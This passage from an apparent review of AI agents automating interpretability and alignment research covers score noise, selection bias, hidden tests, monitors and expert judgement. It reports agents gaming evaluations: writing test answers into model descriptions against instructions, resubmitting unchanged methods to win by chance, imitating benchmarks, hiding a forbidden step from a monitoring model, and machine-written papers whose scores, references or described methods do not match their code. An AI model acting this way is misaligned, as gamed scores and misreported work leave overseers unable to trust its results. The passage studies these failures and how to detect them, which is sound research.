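A question might ask for the prediction when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 5.97). Another might ask which value of x₀ gives a prediction of 8.95 when the other inputs are 0 (the answer is 3). In one illustration with a formula like this, GPT-4o answered three of four questions correctly and failed the one that required working backwards.

The agents produced 467 models in nine runs. One of the best models scored 71% on another 157 questions that the agents never saw. TabPFN, the best existing predictor in the comparison, scored 17% on the same questions. The model's predictions were almost as accurate as TabPFN's.

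Eight of the ten leading models that Singh and colleagues examined decided what to print separately from how they calculated predictions, so the printed description can be simpler than the calculation. Suppose a prediction rises by 1 for each unit of an input up to some point and by 3 after it. A program could print the slope as 2, which is wrong on both sides of that point but may be close enough for many questions. The score therefore measures how useful the printed text is for answering the questions, which is related to, but different from, how faithfully the text describes the program.

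The models did help on a separate task. Singh and colleagues gave four data-analysis agents a package of ten models and had them analyse 13 datasets. GPT-4o scored the results by comparing them with experts' analyses. The agents' average scores rose by 8% to 73%, with the largest gains for the weakest agents. As a control, the team recommended two existing packages in the same words. The reported changes in score were all below 4%, so the wording of the recommendation doesn't explain the improvement.

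| Search | What the agent could change | Could the unit change? |
|---|---|---|
| *SAEScientist-Bench* | Which latent to choose | No |
| Chanin | How the SAE works and trains | No, because the scores require latents |
| Zhong and colleagues | Which signals to read and how to use them | Yes, but the agent found no new one |
| Singh and colleagues | The regression program and its description | Yes, but the program describes data, not a network |

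No agent in a published search seems to have invented a new unit for dividing up a network that a score then confirmed was better. Work of this kind is recent and often appears first in blog posts, so an example may exist. The apparent lack of examples is only weak evidence about what agents can do, because most searches gave them no chance to invent a unit.

The agents may also have been inclined to refine ideas rather than look for new ones. Chanin found that Claude tended to build on the first ideas that worked and had to be pushed towards very different ones.

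### How much luck can add to a score

During the Pando search, Claude Code found that the same version of its program could score 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next. That difference is about three times as large as the final improvement over relevance patching. Claude Code had been using a quick test on four models, and it then switched to a slower test on 40.

A search that keeps the highest score tends to keep lucky candidates, even if none is better than the rest. Suppose N candidates are equally good and the agent scores each one once. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score will exceed the true value by

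σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The last two columns below apply this to noise levels from Chanin's audit of SAEBench, which were about 0.004 for autointerp and 0.021 for TPP with 50 latents.

| Candidates, N | m(N) | False gain on autointerp | False gain on TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
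| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.013 | 0.068 |

The average TPP score in the audit was 0.094. A search through 1,000 equally good SAEs would therefore appear to improve the score by about 72%.

Significance tests designed for a single comparison don't solve this problem. According to the audit, two TPP scores have to differ by 0.083 before the difference is reliable. If a researcher picks two equally good SAEs in advance, the first will beat the second by that much only about 0.3% of the time. But if an agent picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good SAEs, that SAE will beat an equally good baseline, scored once, by that much about a quarter of the time.

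If the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is τ²/(τ² + σ²). If τ were 0.004 on both scores, half of the lead on autointerp would be real, but only 3.5% of the lead on TPP. Among 1,000 candidates, the autointerp winner would really be about 0.009 better than average, and the TPP winner about 0.002.

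The errors may not be independent either. If every candidate is tested on the same randomly chosen passages, some of the error affects them all equally and doesn't change their order, but an agent could then adapt its candidates to those passages. The audit's noise figures also come from repeating each test on one SAE, so they leave out differences caused by the random seed used in training. Including those differences would increase the false gains.

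A commenter on Chanin's post describes the same problem in research that used AlphaEvolve to improve probes, saying that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness". Chanin replied that this was probably happening in his own study too, but that a cheap search could still be worthwhile if it occasionally produced a real insight.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a similar effect in automated searches for programs that call a language model several times to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches picked the best of roughly 50 or more programs, using about 100 questions, some of them repeated. On a new set of questions, the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10%, while that of a hand-written majority-vote program fell by only about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but that doesn't explain why the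 winners lost more.

Luck alone would produce a drop of roughly this size. If each program's true accuracy is 50%, a score based on 100 separate questions has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best of 50 equally good programs would then score about 11 points too high. The real excess could be smaller, because all the programs answered the same questions.

### Hidden tests

A candidate can also score highly by exploiting a loophole, as AlphaEvolve's candidates did when a verifier checked a condition at too few points. Singh and colleagues told their agents not to write the answers to the interpretability questions into the descriptions, but some did anyway. The resulting models did well on the 43 questions the agents could see and much worse on the 157 they couldn't. Most of these models came from Codex at its highest effort setting.

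The correlation between scores on the two sets was 0.65 with the suspicious models left out. Leaving out the models with the largest gaps tends to raise a correlation, so this figure probably somewhat overstates how reliable the visible questions were. Singh and colleagues suggest letting future agents submit models through an interface that never reveals the questions or answers.

Each score reveals a little about a test's hidden questions, so hiding them isn't enough if the agent can make unlimited submissions. A hidden test also stops being independent once researchers use it to choose a winner. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addressed this by using different tests for different purposes. Its agents searched for ways to train a model out of problems such as deception and excessive agreement with users. Because this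 search was over training methods, it involved no unit of analysis, but it was better protected against false gains than the interpretability searches.

Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten such problems, one at a time, and spent up to 48 hours on each. A method had about 30 minutes to train the target model on one AI chip. The tests then came in three stages:

1. **Search.** A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but couldn't see the questions.
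2. **Choice.** The researchers used another benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, to choose among the leading methods.
3. **Final test.** An automated auditor called Petri tried to provoke the original problem in conversations of up to five turns. Nobody used its results to choose a method.

The top method from the search beat the untrained model on the unknown benchmark for all ten problems. On Petri, the chosen methods outperformed no training in almost every comparison. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

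According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and perfect performance on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, and because the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole difference. If all the agents' methods were only as good as the human one, the noise in each score would need a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points for the best of 150 to come out 65 points too high.

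The team also used language models to monitor the agents. One monitor read each method's code before training and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. Another checked that the code matched a written description, which the agent had to complete before seeing any results. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 of the agents' attempts and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents had deliberately exploited the selection effect by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Others had built training data that imitated a benchmark or had hidden a forbidden step from the monitor.

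### Repeated scoring and several unlike scores

Averaging r independent runs of a test divides the noise by √r. Reducing the noise in TPP from 0.021 to 0.004 would take about 28 runs for every candidate. It would take fewer runs to score all the candidates once, score the leaders again, and then give the winner one more fresh test. The last test is necessary because choosing among the leaders reintroduces the bias. If ten leaders were equally good and each had one new TPP score, the highest score would be about 0.032 too high on average. A new score for the winner alone would be right on average, though still noisy.

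Repeated scoring can't expose a loophole, because a description that contains the answers to a test will do well every time. Combining tests with different weaknesses helps, since a candidate then can't succeed by exploiting only one.

Chen and colleagues first measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

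A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, when a perfect score is 1, achieves 0.5 of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks. A method that achieves 0.9 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third has a geometric mean of 0, so it ranks below one that achieves 0.5 on all three, even though its ordinary average is higher (0.6 against 0.5). When agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise to other tests.

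Using several scores also protects against luck if their errors are independent. Among 1,000 equally good candidates, about ten will be in the top 1% on any one score. Each candidate has a one in 10,000 chance of being in the top 1% on two scores, so on average only 0.1 candidates will be.

For SAEs, a search could combine sae-probes with RAVEL to cover both the encoder and the decoder. But valid improvements may not raise every score, because the scores rank similar SAEs inconsistently. When Chanin tried Claude's improvements on language models, TPP sometimes rose while SCR fell. A search that required progress on every SAEBench score would probably reject most small improvements, including real ones.

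### Simple baselines

A high score may also provide little information about the search that produced it. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One samples many independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other also shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score.

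Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The first simple method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts could change with more runs. Still, the counts give little reason to credit a system's results to its more elaborate features until someone has tried a simpler system.

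The last row of Pando's table gives a baseline of this kind, a program that generates 200,000 candidate decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten known answers, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It doesn't use the network's internals, but on models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching at 78.7%. It benefits from being designed around the fact that the rules are decision trees. The program that Claude Code added to list simple rules gave its agent similar help, so some of the improvement in that search may have come from knowledge of the task's format instead of better interpretation of the network.

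On one mathematical problem, changing what the methods searched over mattered much more than the choice of method. The aim was to lower an upper bound on a constant in an inequality. AlphaEvolve had improved the published bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then used a formulation that was easier to optimise and allowed a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

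In interpretability, choosing a unit is part of formulating the problem. If the same pattern holds there, finding a better unit could matter more than searching better within an existing one. But the mathematicians could tell that the new formulation was better because both versions gave bounds on the same constant. A search that replaced latents with weight components would usually have no common number for comparing the two.

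## Whether new units can be found without an automatic score

Scientists have adopted new units without a shared score for comparing them with the old ones. Geneticists, for example, used the gene for decades before anyone knew what genes are made of, so its history is a good test of whether inventing new units requires a verifier.

### How breeding experiments established the gene

In 1856 the monk Gregor Mendel began eight years of experiments on pea plants. When he crossed a line that had round seeds with one that had wrinkled seeds, all the resulting seeds were round. He grew plants from these, let them fertilise themselves, and counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

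Mendel proposed that each plant has two factors for seed shape, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random. The plants that fertilised themselves all had one factor for round seeds (R) and one for wrinkled seeds (r), so their offspring should be RR, Rr, rR and rr equally often. Only rr seeds are wrinkled, so round seeds should outnumber wrinkled ones 3 to 1.

Mendel's explanation was devised to fit a ratio, so that ratio gives it little support. But the explanation also implied that the round seeds were of two kinds, although they looked alike. One third should be RR and grow into plants with only round seeds, while two thirds should be Rr and grow into plants with both round and wrinkled seeds. Mendel grew 565 plants from round seeds. Of these, 193 had only round seeds and 372 had both kinds, a ratio of 1 to 1.93.

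Each generation of peas took a year. Mendel published his results in 1866, but few biologists paid attention until 1900, when other botanists reported similar ratios.

Mendel had concluded that factors for different traits pass to offspring independently, but by 1905 William Bateson and his colleagues had found traits in sweet peas that were inherited together more often than this predicted. A verifier that rejected any unit after a false prediction would have rejected the gene. Geneticists instead kept the gene but dropped the assumption that all genes are inherited independently. They proposed that genes lie along a line, and that two genes separate less often the closer together they are.

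In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant tested this idea on fruit flies, which can produce a new generation in about two weeks. The genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes separated in 29.7% of offspring, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3.0%. If the three genes lie in that order, the first and last should separate in about 32.7%. He measured 33.7%. Strong evidence that genes consist of DNA came only in 1944.

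The choice of trait mattered too. Around 1900, statisticians could predict children's heights from their parents' heights without using genes. A contest scored on predicting height would probably have favoured their formulas over Mendel's factors. Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that many genes acting together could produce the same relationship between parents' and children's heights.

The gene could therefore be tested with counts that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the theory. People still had to decide which traits to count, what to do when a prediction failed and whether the idea was important, and they underestimated its importance for 34 years.

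Judgement can also lead researchers to keep a bad idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists abandoned it only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

### Research that experiments can check

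In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as intended.

- In "number go up" research, people ask whether a precise measure improved.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. Carlsmith includes mathematics here because people have reliable ways to check it.
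- In conceptual research, such as philosophy, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the question in time, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing.

The categories depend on whether the work can be checked, not on how much insight it needs. Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science, despite its conceptual depth, because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. By the same standard, the discovery of the gene was also normal science.

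Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science because experts in fields like physics and biology have a good record of reaching agreement. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements persist. He counts circuit analysis as empirical work. In a footnote to the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about evaluating alignment research, makes an exception for interpretability because people can see and verify its results.

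If they are right, agents could look for new units without a number to maximise. But a proposed unit belongs to normal science only if it leads to different predictions from its rivals. The explanation of the bracket circuit predicted a specific failure, which researchers then observed. The six-latent and nine-latent dictionaries for colours and shapes both fit the same activations perfectly. Unless they lead to different predictions about something else, choosing between them is conceptual research.

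One reply to Carlsmith was that normal science also depends on conceptual progress. He agreed that it requires conceptual thinking, but said scientists can still test the results against experiments. The discussion also raised the question of how anyone could tell whether an AI trained to produce verifiable insights was missing many others. This is a serious problem when searching for units, because a test can reject a bad proposal but can't show that the agent overlooked a better one.

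Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, are less optimistic about human judgement. They distinguish crisp tasks, with clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. The hardest are fuzzy tasks on which people make systematic mistakes. Even a well-run experiment can involve such a task, since someone has to decide what the result implies. Training agents to win approval makes this worse, because the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

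They acknowledge that later research usually corrects such errors, but they mainly fear that developers will release a dangerous system before that happens. A bad unit of analysis would mostly waste researchers' time, unless somebody relied on it to declare a model safe.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents do research without a score to improve. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors graded the results as if reviewing for the conference, and gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

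One of the tasks resembled a search for a new unit. The agent had to find a signal for when a model for tables of data was receiving data unlike the kind it was designed for. The agent tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on arguing that the model's internals contained no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

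The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests and did not find better ones. Geneticists faced a similar choice in 1905, when they had to decide whether a failed prediction counted against the gene or only against one assumption about it.

The agents were better at judging their work than at improving it. Each could ask a separate reviewing agent to read the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance and noticed many of the faults that the authors later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats. When a more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

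Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviews might guide training, but they can't say how accurate the reviews were. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The study also covers only two questions, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, and the team plans to test newer models.

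### Claims that don't match the evidence

A judge who reads only a paper has to trust its account of what the agent did. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) checked such accounts in 75 machine-written papers. Five research systems each wrote three papers on each of five problems in computer systems, such as scheduling transactions. The table shows how many failures they found.

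| System | Reported score did not reproduce | Code broke the task's rules | References that don't exist | Method described differs from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
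| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

Of 60 reported scores, 18 failed to reproduce, and 36 of 75 papers described a method that differed substantially from the code. One paper reported a score of 25.39, although its submitted solution scored 22.79, because the model writing the paper took the number from a different experiment.

These figures don't all measure dishonesty or bad research. Some AutoResearchClaw programs failed because helper files were missing. AI Scientist-v2 was designed for a different kind of task, and Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its second and fourth columns with those of other systems. They also built ScientistOne, the system that performed best, to pass the kind of check they were applying.

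A mismatch between the described method and the code would matter most for a new unit of analysis. An agent could describe an original way of dividing up a network while its code used an ordinary one, and an expert might approve the description. Programs can catch some of these failures by rerunning the code and looking up the references. Comparing a description with code still takes judgement, and passing every check wouldn't show that the unit was worth having.

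### Language models as judges of new ideas

Language models could judge far more proposals than experts can. But *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) claims that such judges inevitably favour ideas within existing knowledge. If so, they would tend to reject the most original units.

The evidence offered for this claim is weak. Yu and colleagues support it by citing earlier work, and their own experiment didn't test whether GPT-5 made more mistakes on unfamiliar ideas. They asked judges to predict from a paper's abstract whether reviewers for ICLR, another AI conference, had given it an average rating above 5.5. GPT-5 was right 53% of the time, people 65%, and a small model trained on past reviews 72%. With only 100 abstracts, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points. The team used the small model to screen ideas, but its training could also teach it any preference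 that reviewers have for familiar work.

Other studies found different biases. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model correctly identified any of the "not novel" ideas, because the models tended to find something new in everything. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) report in *Think-Probe-Respond* that models reason about novelty much as experts do but tend towards a verdict of "medium novel". A judge with these biases would accept familiar ideas and fail to pick out exceptional ones.

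Judges also seem to do worse on the kind of proposal that an automated search produces. According to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), their accuracy dropped, sometimes to below chance, when language models had written the less novel ideas. Giving a judge related papers sometimes made it call an idea novel that a judge relying on its own knowledge had correctly dismissed.

Presentation can also mislead judges. A judge that sees only the text can favor an idea because its description leaves out the earlier work it resembles. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compared researchers' own revisions of 26 ideas with quick rewrites by a language model that had no access to the literature. A text-only judge found the rewrite more novel in 19 cases and the researchers' version in 3, with no consistent preference in the rest. On a measure of verified novelty, the rewrites' lead shrank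 to 13 cases against 9.

Even an accurate judge of novelty would solve only part of the problem, since a new unit can be useless.

### How many candidates a search can afford

People can recognise a good unit that no existing score would reward, as FunSearch's users did when they noticed a symmetry in its output. But human judgement is slow. Kirgis and colleagues say that an expert needs days to grade a paper in depth. If each proposal took two days, one person would need four working weeks to judge ten proposals and almost nine years to judge 1,000.

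Expert judgement is also noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If that half is random error, the correlation between a review score and a paper's true quality is about 0.71.

This makes it possible to compare a few expert reviews with many cheap scores. If quality and errors follow normal distributions, the highest-scoring of N candidates will on average exceed the average candidate's quality by

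ρ × m(N) standard deviations,

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality, and m(N) is the same average maximum as in the calculation of false gains.

| Way of choosing | Correlation with quality, ρ | Candidates | Average advantage of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1 | 10 | 1.54 |
| One expert review each | 0.71 | 10 | 1.09 |
| Rough automatic score | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 |
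| Score unrelated to quality | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

A rough score applied to 1,000 candidates can therefore find a better one than a perfect judge choosing among ten. The score needs a correlation with quality of only about 0.34 to match giving ten candidates one expert review each. This assumes that no candidate exploits a loophole in the score, and a larger search is more likely to turn up one that does. For a new kind of unit, researchers also have few examples of known quality for estimating the correlation, which could be close to zero.

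Using a language model to screen proposals for experts would save time, but it would also let persuasive mistakes through. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a real improvement, and the model approves every good proposal and 5% of the others. Experts would then receive about 50 bad proposals for every good one, and the bad ones would have been selected for looking good.

A search that relies on expert judgement can therefore evaluate only tens of candidates, compared with the million or so that FunSearch used, and its success depends mostly on how good the proposals are. A batch of ten has a 1% chance of containing a real improvement if one proposal in 1,000 is an improvement, and a 40% chance if one in 20 is.
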